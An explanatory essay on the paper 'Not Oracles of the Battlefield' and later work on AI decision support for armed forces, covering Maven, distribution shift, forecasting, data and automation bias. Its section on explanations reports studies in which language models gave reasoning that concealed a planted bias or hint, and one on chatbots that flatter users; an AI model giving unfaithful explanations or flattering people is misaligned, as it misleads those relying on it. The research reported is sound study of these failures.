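# "Not Oracles of the Battlefield": Safety Considerations for AI-Based Military Decision Support Systems

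## What the paper is and what it means by decision support

An AI decision support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses artificial intelligence to gather and interpret information, or to suggest options, for a person who then decides. Armed forces use such systems to spot possible targets, track their own units and plan supplies. Military staffs have used other decision aids for decades, such as weather forecasts, formulas for a weapon's effect on a given target, and computer models of whole campaigns. AI adds the ability to process many kinds of data at once, faster than any staff can read them.

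*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco et al., 2024) is a nine-page conference paper on how far a commander should rely on that capacity. Probasco and colleagues wrote it for senior officers who must decide whether, when and how to use an AI-DSS. The Pentagon already had long guidance on the responsible use of AI, but they wanted something simpler, for people who will never read a model's documentation. The paper appeared on 16 October 2024 in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society. Emelia Probasco, Matthew Burtell and Helen Toner wrote from Georgetown University, and Tim G. J. Rudner from New York University. Toner and Rudner had earlier written a series of primers on how machine learning fails.

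In April 2025, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre, published a longer, revised version, *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the argument but changes some details. Below, "the 2024 paper" refers to the original and "the 2025 brief" to the revised version.

The title of the 2024 paper comes from a story in Herodotus. In the sixth century BCE, Croesus, king of Lydia, asked the oracles of Greece and Libya whether he should march against the Persians, and was told that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He marched and destroyed his own. Probasco and colleagues grant that software and oracles are very different, and use the story only to illustrate a commander's longing for clarity and foresight. They don't discuss the fact that the oracle's answer was true and Croesus misinterpreted it.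 A good part of their advice concerns that same step, from a system's output to the belief a commander forms about it.

### Where decision support begins and ends

A footnote in both texts limits decision support to cases in which a human uses an AI system to make a decision. This excludes physical control, such as guiding a missile in the last part of its flight or steering a swarm of drones. It also excludes autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets with no further human decision.

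Read strictly, the footnote's definition of decision support excludes two of the paper's examples. "Not Oracles of the Battlefield" lists command and control of remote units as a decision-support task. Its appendix also includes a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that seeks algorithms able to take "human-off-the-loop" decisions in fields such as combat medical triage.

In the 2025 brief, Probasco and colleagues also narrow the subject to the operational level of war, between single engagements and national strategy, where a headquarters coordinates logistics, targets and several units. They exclude tools for buying equipment, tools for monitoring the world in peacetime, and tactical aids such as ARCAS, a guidance system for an assault rifle. They concede that the line between the levels is not always clear and that some products serve more than one.

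"Not Oracles of the Battlefield" sorts AI-based military decision support into three kinds. Situational awareness means knowing what is there, for example by mapping friendly and enemy forces. Planning and execution covers what to do about it, such as drafting courses of action, the candidate plans a staff presents to its commander. Prediction concerns what will happen next. For example, vendors and officials have proposed using AI to forecast popular uprisings.

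Companies seldom sell these separately. Scale AI, Palantir, Anduril and Rebellion Defense all advertise tools that show the battlefield and also help to plan or to predict. Tools for all these tasks use the same technologies: software that merges data from many sensors, computer vision that picks out objects in images and, more recently, large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. This is awkward for commanders, who may see the results of different tasks on one screen even though they deserve different degrees of trust. An analyst can check a vehicle the software has marked on a satellite image by looking at the image, but nobody can check a forecast of an uprising until the date has passed.

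### What the authors looked at

The evidence behind this scheme is thin, as "Not Oracles of the Battlefield" acknowledges. It comes from a survey of systems, most of them American, that companies advertise or governments have requested. The appendix to the 2024 paper has 11 entries. The appendix to the 2025 brief has 14, adding a product of the consultancy Accenture, the US military's Maven Smart System, and the Israeli systems known as Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy. Each entry is little more than a name and a sentence or two of description, usually from the seller or the sponsoring agency.

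"Not Oracles of the Battlefield" bases its warnings on published research about machine learning in general and about how people treat automated advice. It includes no experiments or product tests, and it states that its authors had no exact information about how each system works inside. A commander can therefore use it to decide what to ask about a product from Palantir or Scale AI, but not to judge how well the product performs. The 2024 paper also says that the pace of AI would soon make any detailed analysis irrelevant. The 2025 brief leaves this remark out, which may have been wise, because the same reasoning would justify never examining the systems at all.

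"Not Oracles of the Battlefield" cites a 2022 literature review which found that few tactical or operational models that go beyond physics have ever been adequately validated. Militaries used such models long before AI-DSS and still do, to structure a decision or challenge a planner's assumptions.

### Maven, and the 20 people who did the work of 2,000

Commanders have to combine the state of their own forces with intelligence about the enemy, terrain, weather and civilians, all of which is incomplete and changing. Officials have high hopes for AI, and the paper quotes a Russian statement about "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment". Australian defence scientists were less optimistic in 2020, writing that high-level strategy decisions were beyond the AI of the time.

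In the United States, the case for these systems rests largely on Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring machine learning into operations. The 18th Airborne Corps, an army formation that deploys at short notice, turned it into a tool for artillery during the Scarlet Dragon exercises. The corps's first experiment, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but by 2022 Maven was central to its targeting.

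Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, described how it works:

1. Maven collects imagery and other sensor data from military and commercial sources.
2. Computer vision algorithms highlight images that may show a target, and intelligence analysts review them.
3. Soldiers choose targets, and the software carries each request up the chain of command.
4. Once a commander approves, the target goes to a firing unit.
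5. Analysts examine the damage and store their assessment in the same system, which also maps friendly forces.

Without Maven, staff do all this by hand, down to matching the munition to the target.

The same study is the source of a figure often cited in discussions of military AI. Probasco reported that the corps, with roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of Operation Iraqi Freedom, the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell drew on more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

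Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The corps supplied data from the system under an agreement with CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The study is about how the army got Maven built, and Probasco judged the details of its use unsuitable for publication, so the reader never learns what "performance" means in the comparison. The study gives no error rate and no source for the 2,000. It also compares a war with a series of exercises that end with live fire at practice targets.

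The count also covers only the targeting cell. At least 21 companies worked on Maven, and some interviewees put the number as high as 70. Their engineers sat beside the soldiers and reworked the software in 90-day cycles. Soldiers switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling, which suggests that unusually alert users deserve some of the credit. The saving in labour is probably real, since the software replaces a great deal of copying, calling and waiting. But the ratio compares only headcounts, so it cannot show whether the 20 people chose the right targets.

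Army leaders want to go faster. Probasco reported that their goal was to make a thousand decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people shared that load evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

Maven has spread quickly. It had 20,000 active users in 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports later figures from James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official: about 50,000 people in January 2026 and over 100,000 by 22 September. Between those dates, the US used Maven in Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, which gives it an established place in the Pentagon's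 acquisition system. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October, and *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Coast Guard is pursuing it too.

Maven now has more uses as well as more users. The 2025 brief still treats it as an example of a narrowly scoped system, because the corps used it for artillery. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported that by September 2026 it also supported logistics, readiness and budgeting. Stanley said that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, and Croxton (2026) appeared under the headline *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. If clear limits make a system easy to trust, as the brief argues, the main American example has been moving away from them.

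### The case for wider use

Probasco does not oppose that expansion. In *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET brief from July, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) start from the 20-against-2,000 result and look for other staff work that might produce similar gains. They cite only the 2024 case study for the figure. They define an AI-DSS by six functions, all of which a system must perform.

| Function | What the software does | Example |
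|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of all kinds and links it in one knowledge base | Imagery, intelligence reports, weather, stock levels |
| Generate | Produces information that fits one user's role | A list of units likely to run short of ammunition |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | A screen that a watch officer arranges for one task |
| Automate | Carries out steps that follow from a decision | Fire orders that go to artillery units after human approval |
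| Share | Gives other authorised users the same picture | A version with secret details removed for an ally |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing systems | A link to the army's artillery control software |

This notion is wider than the one in the 2024 paper because "automate" and "interface" cover what happens after the decision. A human still approves the strike, but software then sends the order to the guns, replacing the clerk or officer who once retyped it and might have noticed something odd. Retyping also causes errors, and the authors count its removal as a benefit.

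"Not Oracles of the Battlefield" discusses two cases, one of which is supplying artillery ammunition. Units now report their stocks on forms that are reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate, and planners coordinate by voice, email and chat. Maven already holds the planned targets, so it could help forecast demand, keep a draft order ready for a commander to review, and plan deliveries much as parcel companies do.

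The other case is the joint air tasking cycle, in which US forces match aircraft, crews, weapons and tankers to targets. The cycle takes 72 hours, and the target list closes 36 hours before the aircraft fly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think scheduling software could cut the time needed to allocate aircraft from 12–18 hours to a few hours, including review. They would leave the choice of weapons and the detailed planning of each mission to experienced people.

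Neither system exists. "Not Oracles of the Battlefield" bases the expected savings on analogies with Maven and with FedEx, UPS and Amazon, whose drivers do not work in combat. Its better argument does not depend on those savings. Planners today keep target lists in separate spreadsheets and slides. When someone moves a site from the target list to the no-strike list, an old copy at another headquarters may still mark it for attack. A single shared record would prevent that error if someone kept it up to date.

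The main obstacle, in their view, is data rather than software. A scheduling tool may find two aircraft and two pilots for a mission, but the mission depends on whether those pilots are qualified to fire the missile, which is recorded in their squadron's own files. They want the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to get such data shared. President Trump has since ordered a rebranding of that office, now the SIO. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that experts want it to publish more, as its predecessor did. This matters to outsiders who survey these systems from public material.

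Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also list risks, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence contradicts it. They add that operators generally lack tools to warn them when an AI output is likely to be wrong.

### Three questions for a commander

A commander who cannot look inside a system can still question the people who supply it and the people who will use it. Probasco and colleagues organise both texts around three such questions:

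- **Scope:** How clearly has anyone defined what the system should and should not do?
- **Data:** Do the examples from which the model learned support the conclusions it now gives?
- **Human-machine interaction:** How do operators understand the output, and what can the people and the machine, taken as one system, do well or badly in the setting at hand?

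## Scope and data: when a system's output can be trusted

A commander can ask a supplier the first two questions before anyone uses the system. On scope, Probasco and colleagues start with very narrow tools. One works out which areas a sniper at a given point cannot see. Another checks documents before a government shows them to allies. Anyone can say what such a tool is for, test it on that task and notice when somebody uses it for another. The authors then name four things that make scope harder to judge: context shifts, prediction, loosely defined tools and irreducible uncertainty.

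### Context shifts

A context shift, or distribution shift, is a difference between the conditions in a model's training examples and those in which people use it. A deep learning model learns whatever patterns distinguish its training examples, and those patterns may not hold elsewhere. In 2020, models that had forecast shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail because the pandemic had changed people's habits. Software that classifies sentiment in one dialect of Arabic may misclassify it in another.

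The authors' main example is flood mapping. They set an aerial view of Houston beside views of Orenburg in Russia and Liers in Germany, and warn that a model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston would not necessarily find them in the other two places. The landscapes look very different, but the images come from three separate sources, and the authors report no test of a Houston model on Orenburg or Liers. The example therefore shows what a shift looks like but not how much it would reduce a model's accuracy.

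Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, told The Wire China in 2026 that the project's image recognition became less accurate outside the desert. In the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was green, accuracy fell to 30% or lower. A review of the book, *Point, click, destroy*, puts the earlier success rate in Afghanistan at 70%. In Ukraine, detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms could not pick out objects in snow, or tell a working tank from one that had lost its turret, so they were useless for assessing damage. The US then gathered new satellite images of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, the vendors retrained their algorithms, and the scores began to recover. Manson pointed out that this took time, which is a serious drawback in the first days of a war.

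Neither source defines accuracy. A detector can miss tanks or mark tractors as tanks, and a single percentage does not distinguish between these errors. Maven's developers also struggled to find a baseline for human analysts. The fall from 70% to 30% is therefore more useful to a commander than either figure alone. Since 2023 the US has collected many images of Chinese ships and has shown its top general a model that recognises a Chinese destroyer. But Manson said that accuracy at sea was still not where anyone would want it, and that on a boat with one camera a drop of spray can interrupt tracking.

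Pierson (2026) takes nearly the opposite view in *Sensing the Threat*. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US agency that handles satellite imagery, argues that computer vision is mature and that institutions are too slow to adopt it. But Pierson also warns that models with static training data quickly go out of date, and that approval processes keep them from being updated. An analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, while someone choosing a target may need to tell a T-72 from a T-90, and the enemy keeps modifying both. The two accounts are compatible if the technology works well where somebody keeps retraining it. However, Pierson does not discuss the fact that each retrained model is a new model, to which the old test results no longer fully apply.

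Researchers can measure the effect of a shift in conditions before a system is used in war. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), one of them at the West Point military academy, simulated aerial images in six kinds of weather, trained one detector on each, and tested the detectors on mixtures of weather that none of them had seen. Commanders could ask for the same kind of test with their own terrain and season.

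Operators don't always notice a decline in performance, and the software may not reveal it. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an older article, describes an algorithm that was right 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. An official blamed the training data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco likewise call the confidence estimates of image classifiers "often dubious".

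### Missiles, weather and uprisings

To assess a claim that a system can tell a commander what will happen next, Probasco and colleagues ask how well people understand the process being predicted and how directly anyone has observed it. They don't reject all such claims.

| Forecast | What governs the outcome | What forecasters can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Where a ballistic missile will land | Well-understood physics | The trajectory itself |
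| Next week's weather | Reasonably well-understood physics | A long, dense record from the same environment |
| Whether a population will revolt | No known laws | Words and actions, which reveal opinions only indirectly |

"Not Oracles of the Battlefield" calls for extra scrutiny of any prediction that does not rest on both well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data. Even weather forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead, yet the defence contractor Leidos advertises "accurate, global forecasts" of instability up to five years ahead.

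Military campaign models, such as TACWAR and STORM, fall between weather forecasts and predictions of an uprising. They combine physical limits with statistics from past wars and mere assumptions. The 2022 literature review found that most models of this sort lacked adequate validation. They are hard to validate because validation requires comparing forecasts with outcomes, and a war, unlike a missile test, cannot be repeated.

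The gap between simulated and real combat matters more when developers use simulated battles to train AI. "Not Oracles of the Battlefield" notes that simulated data help only as far as the simulation resembles reality. A system trained in an unvalidated combat model may become very good at winning in that model, and more simulation would not reveal how the model differs from real combat.

### From the "battle buddy" to the agent

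Large language models raise the scope problem in another form. Early demonstrations by Palantir and Scale AI in 2023 showed what Probasco and colleagues call an all-purpose "battle buddy", a single chatbot that would identify enemy units, look up facts about a country, analyse intelligence, draft courses of action and send commands to a remotely piloted vehicle. Nobody can test so many tasks thoroughly. Because users talk to the chatbot, they may also come to treat it as a companion and ask for things that no one has tested.

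The authors do not object to LLMs as such, provided that someone defines a list of tasks for them. In the 2025 brief they add a subtler case, in which a trained intelligence officer reading an LLM's summary of reports can spot a missing indicator or an invented fact, but a senior commander without that background cannot. The software and its output are the same for both readers, so a description of scope has to cover the reader as well as the task.

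Since then the Pentagon has moved from chatbots to agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on a user's behalf. A June 2026 press release from the Department of War, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders "within seconds". The department says Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself, and promises rigorous testing.

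On paper, these agents have a narrower role than the battle buddy in that they send no commands to weapons. But their role is also wider, because they search constantly and select what to show, whereas a chatbot waits for a question. A commander can examine the options on the screen but cannot easily tell which ones the software left out.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports two doubts. Vishal Sikka, a former senior executive of the software company SAP, argues that some tasks need more computation than an LLM performs for each word-like unit it handles. This is a weak objection to agents, which can take more steps or pass a calculation to ordinary software. The more troubling doubt comes from an unnamed defence intelligence official who does not work on Agent Network. The official described a department in which many offices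 are starting to use agents and people can build their own, and said that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge and governing them all will be nearly impossible. If users build their own tools, it is unclear who would write down the tools' limits, let alone test them. There could be many such users. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI service, has reached 1.5 million users.

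Some companies offer narrower products. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) describes WarClaw, an agent that former military operators trained on military tasks. This training should reduce context shifts, but it doesn't fully limit the tool's scope, because people who can make requests in ordinary language will still ask for things its makers never considered.

### Coins and opponents

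In its pitch, *Agentic Warfare*, Scale AI promises "force guided by foresight". Probasco and colleagues respond to such hopes, and to the Russian statement about eliminating uncertainty, with the example of a coin.

Suppose a coin lands heads with chance *p*, and an observer estimates *p* from *n* flips. The typical error of the estimate is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For a fair coin, that is 0.05 after 100 flips, 0.005 after 10,000 and 0.0005 after a million. By then the observer knows *p* almost exactly, but still has only a 50% chance of predicting the next flip correctly. This remaining uncertainty is irreducible, meaning that neither more data nor a better model removes it.

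"Not Oracles of the Battlefield" then compares asking for an enemy's next move to asking what an opponent will play in rock, paper, scissors. It treats this example and the coin as the same kind of thing, but an opponent, unlike a coin, may have habits. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Someone who has noticed this can gain an advantage by always playing paper, which will win half the rounds, draw a quarter and lose a quarter.

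In rock-paper-scissors, playing paper against an opponent who favors rock works until the opponent notices and switches to scissors. Paper then loses every round. To be safe from forecasts, a player must choose at random, giving each move a one-in-three chance. Against such a player, no forecaster, human or machine, can expect to be right more than a third of the time. An enemy, unlike a coin, can also react to a forecast. If that happens, the forecasting system has caused its own context shift, because the old data no longer describe how the enemy behaves.

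War is also less predictable than rock-paper-scissors, because the outcome can depend on details that the game leaves out. The 2025 brief gives the example of a rock the size of a pebble against scissors made of titanium.

### Predicting people better than chance

One objection to the coin comparison is that real armies don't behave randomly. They need roads, fuel and tolerable weather, and their commanders have habits, so someone with good data should do better than guessing.

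*Raven Sentry* (Spahr, 2024) describes an AI system that NATO's intelligence staff built with commercial engineers to warn of attacks on district and provincial centres in Afghanistan. The analysts knew that some insurgent attacks occurred in the same places, at the same time of year and with the same weapons as attacks on Soviet forces in the 1980s. Attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 40°F (about 4°C), the moon was less than 30% lit and it was not raining. The team trained the system on three databases of past attacks, then used it to monitor satellite images, news and social media for unusual movement. It usually issued a warning only when several anomalies coincided.

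By October 2020 the analysts put the system's accuracy at about 70%. In tests it predicted more than 41 attacks in five violent provinces, mostly with over 48 hours' notice. This is decent evidence that a coin toss is a poor model of an insurgency. The strength of the evidence is unclear because Spahr, who was chief of staff of the intelligence directorate during much of the work, doesn't define the 70% or give a false alarm rate. The team accepted false alarms on purpose, as doctors do in cancer screening. The missing rate matters because a system that issued a warning every week would also predict most attacks in a province where they are frequent.

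Raven Sentry also had the narrow scope that Probasco and colleagues recommend. Its analysts treated each warning as a reason to look more closely at a place. It ran full-time for less than a year before the war ended, which gave the Taliban little time to adapt to it. Spahr expects future enemies to adapt to such systems, and recalls that Iraqi insurgents burned tyres to blind the optics of US aircraft.

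Newer evidence comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of how well AI systems predict future events. According to Epoch AI, some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and others come from databases, including one on armed conflict. The test uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

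The human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led AI by 0.017 points and projected that AI would catch up in November. In July, four months ahead of that projection, the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

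AI can forecast human affairs about as well as the best human forecasters can, at least on these questions. Three things limit what a commander can conclude from this.

An AI system that forecasts as well as human superforecasters still scores closer to an uninformed guess than to a perfect score. Lightning Rod Labs' *AI reaches human superforecaster range* gives the superforecasters' median as 69.3 on a ForecastBench scale where 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect.

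Forecasting results also depend on which questions are asked. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, objected in *Not So Fast* that many questions can be settled from public records, such as whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. Its clients ask about new situations with little data. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that no forecaster on ForecastBench, human or AI, had clearly beaten the market price supplied with the question. Of those with enough settled questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price. Copying the market price is a good strategy when there is one, but no public market exists for where an enemy brigade will cross a river on a given day, and the people who know are trying to hide it.

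Test results can also be distorted by leakage, in which a model has already seen the answer in its training data or through a careless web search. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, concludes that tests of parity have not yet been rigorous enough to rule out leakage or chance. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites work showing that a model cannot reliably simulate ignorance when instructed to disregard what it has learned. A system that a vendor demonstrates on a past war may therefore be recalling the outcome rather than forecasting it. Commanders should ask for forecasts that the vendor recorded before the event.

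The objection succeeds if the coin example is read literally, because forecasts can beat chance where behaviour recurs, leaves a record and changes slowly. "Not Oracles of the Battlefield" accepts that AI may remove some uncertainty and denies only that it can remove all of it. There is still little evidence that AI can predict a single secret decision much better than a good analyst can when the opponent expects to be watched.

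### What the data can support

The second question is whether the training data support the system's conclusions. This depends first on the quality of the data. Weather is again the easy case, because forecasters have plentiful measurements from the environment they want to predict. Maven's developers had a harder time. Manson recounts that they gained access to years of stored drone video but found it unusable with current systems. Volunteers from the armed services labelled images inconsistently, and some became so frustrated that they wrote expletives on them. The agency that oversees part of the project now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

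Plentiful data can still be skewed. A unit with bad communications may misreport its own position, and one busy sensor can flood the system with data about a single area. Some enemies hide or deceive better than others, so the enemy shown most clearly on a map may be the one who matters least. Social media over-represent some groups, and what people post may not match what they do. Raven Sentry's developers found social media less helpful than satellite imagery, which supports the doubts in "Not Oracles of the Battlefield" about predicting revolts from online sentiment. Raven Sentry's own data were skewed towards attacks that journalists had noticed, because the team found past attacks through press reports.

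Scarcity of data is harder to fix. Social media posts number in the billions, but the authors count "hundreds at most" of uprisings to learn from. Armies also have little data on rare weapons that an enemy conceals. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes one response, in which researchers used generative AI to add camouflage to pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without altering the vehicles' shape. This is a sensible use of artificial data because the shape of a tank is well known. It would be harder to justify for uprisings, because nobody knows their typical pattern with the same certainty.

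Where cases are scarce, Probasco and colleagues prefer traditional intelligence analysis, which can draw on knowledge of a particular place and its people. LLMs have weakened this argument somewhat because they can learn from histories and news as well as from tables of a few hundred past uprisings. But checking a model's output still requires past cases to compare it with, so having only a few hundred limits how well anyone can do that.

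The 2024 paper has a useful example, omitted from the 2025 brief, of two ways a system could warn a commander about unrest. It could display "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", or it could report that in 90% of cases with indicators X, Y and Z, unrest followed within a certain number of weeks. The paper calls the first a prediction and the second awareness. That distinction is too sharp, since any commander who reads the second will make a prediction from it. The second still has the advantage of prompting the commander to ask how many cases there were, where they occurred, who chose the indicators, and whether they were chosen after the results were known.

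The number of past cases alone greatly affects how precise a estimated rate can be. If unrest followed in 9 cases out of 10, the 95% interval for the underlying rate (the range of values reasonably compatible with that record) would run from roughly 56% to 99.7%. With 900 cases out of 1,000, it would run from roughly 88% to 92%. A system would show the commander "90%" either way. Even these intervals are optimistic, because they apply only if the cases are independent and the new one resembles them. Ten revolts that spread from one country to the next in a single spring, for example, are closer to one case than to ten.

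### Training data and operational data

The headline question in "Not Oracles of the Battlefield" is only about training data, the examples from which a model learned. But much of the paper's discussion of skew concerns operational data, the sensor feeds and databases that a system reads while in use. Even a perfectly trained model will mislead its users if a unit reports the wrong position.

In their later brief, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco separate problems with training data from problems with operational data. A classifier trained on European winters but used to find tanks in a desert has a training data problem. Operational data fail when they are too sparse, when an enemy has poisoned them, or when they differ from the training data. Their example of such a difference is a model trained on sharp images that receives only blurred ones in combat.

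The second kind of failure can start in any of a system's data sources. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the US command for the Middle East fed Maven from 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has since grown. As an illustration, if each source were sound on 99 days out of 100 and failed independently, all 179 would be sound together on only about one day in six. Most faults would be harmless, and some sources would expose errors in others. But a supplier's test results cover only the model on the day of the test, so someone at the headquarters still has to find out which feeds are wrong each day.

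## How people and organisations use the output

Operators have to notice a bad data feed or a wrong answer. Probasco and colleagues therefore treat the operator and the machine as one system, and their third question is what the two can do together in a given setting.

Suppose software gives wrong advice in 5 cases out of 100, and a reviewer catches half of those errors but overrides 2% of the correct advice. The review removes 2.5 errors and adds 1.9, leaving 4.4. If the reviewer catches only a fifth of the errors, 5.9 remain, which is worse than the software alone. In general, if the software is right with probability *a*, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *d* of its correct advice, their combined error rate is (1−*a*)(1−*c*) + *ad*. A supplier can measure *a* in a laboratory, but measuring *c* and *d* requires tests with real operators.

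### Explanations that hide the reason

A reviewer who doubts an LLM's advice can ask the model for reasons, but Probasco and colleagues warn that those reasons may be fabricated, citing two studies.

The first is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues. They gave two models, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0, multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks and told them to reason step by step. They then biased the prompts, either by making (A) the answer to every worked example or by having the user suggest an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models justified the biased answers in their written reasoning, and mentioned the bias in only one of the 426 such explanations that the researchers reviewed. A general who reveals which course of action he prefers could similarly get a well-argued case for it that doesn't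 mention his influence.

Those models are now very old. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar test on models trained to reason at length before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted hint in about 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. That is a clear improvement, but most explanations still left out a hint that had changed the answer.

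Probasco and colleagues write that "unfaithful explanations" can make users more likely to accept wrong recommendations. They cite *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), in which Gagan Bansal and colleagues had online workers judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. An AI about as accurate as the workers gave them advice, sometimes with an explanation. Explanations made the workers more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

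The study by Bansal and colleagues does not support the sentence as written. Its explanations for the reviews highlighted words that had influenced the model or that an expert had picked out, and people wrote the explanations for the logic questions. The study did not test rationales invented by an LLM or compare faithful explanations with unfaithful ones. Its finding is arguably more awkward for a commander, because it means that faithful explanations can also make a reader less careful. The study also found that people with AI advice did better than either people or AI alone, and that explanations added nothing to this gain. Neither the 2024 paper nor the 2025 brief mentions that.

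Later work is closer to the concern raised in "Not Oracles of the Battlefield". Defense One (2026) reported on a February paper from Princeton about chatbots that flatter their users. The researchers found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour affected people much as evidence chosen to confirm their views would. People became more confident but got no closer to the truth.

### Automation bias in the laboratory and in combat

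Automation bias does not depend on explanations. In one of the most relevant experiments, published in 2007, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman gave 18 people a simulated targeting task with software that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Some versions only organised the information, while others recommended a decision. Reliable help made people faster. But when the 80% software was wrong, people's accuracy fell more if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information, probably because they had stopped looking at the raw data. Users may catch a smaller share of a better model's errors, even though it makes fewer of them.

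Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a far larger experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. This gives some support for training as a remedy, but also suggests that a one-day course could do harm. However, the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake.

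Evidence from soldiers is harder to find. The US Army has been trying generative AI in planning and command exercises for several years, but *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) calls its true effect on human thinking and decisions "unexplored".

Defense One also reported a January finding from the Wharton business school that people who use LLMs spend less and less time checking the results or using their own judgement. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender", and say that users rely on the AI's judgement even when they know it is wrong. If this holds for military staff, training them to spot errors will do little to stop them relying on output they already know is wrong.

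The 2025 brief cites two weapons systems, Patriot and Aegis, as examples of people deferring to algorithms, but describes no incidents. Patriot is a good example. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, which the system had misclassified as a missile, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

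General suspicion of software is not a solution, because people can also make mistakes by not believing a system that is right. In the best-known Aegis case, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The disaster led the Navy to study decisions under stress, in a project that the brief also cites.

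### Can a human check the answer?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, told *MIT Technology Review* in April 2025 that keeping a "human in the loop" to review a model's output is not always a meaningful safeguard. Khlaaf argued that when a model draws on thousands of data points, no person can sift through them to check whether its conclusion is wrong.

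Probasco and colleagues call humans "the last line of defense". They think this defence can work with training and with tools designed around the weaknesses of both people and software. They also think AI might even help people make better decisions under stress.

Training answers only part of Khlaaf's objection. It may help an officer who could check the output but doesn't bother, but it cannot help even an alert officer who has no practical way to check. Software can sometimes be designed to provide a way. If it labels a building a barracks, showing a recent photograph beside an older one, each with its date, may let an analyst test the claim in a minute. But if it scores how likely a man is to belong to an armed group, based on hundreds of weak signals from his phone and contacts, no single picture can confirm the score. Khlaaf is right about this second kind of output, and a commander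 who cannot say what an independent check would consist of should not count the reviewer as a safeguard.

Even where a check exists, people need the skill to carry it out. In *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (*Foreign Affairs*, August 2026), Probasco argues that reliance on AI may wear away the judgement officers need to supervise it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) make a similar case in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, drawing on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who valued a commander's ability to grasp a whole situation at a glance. They argue that this ability grows through practice, so an officer who always starts from the software's answer may never acquire it. They also warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone uses the same models and so misses the same things. This makes a second opinion from another headquarters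 less valuable if both headquarters used Maven.

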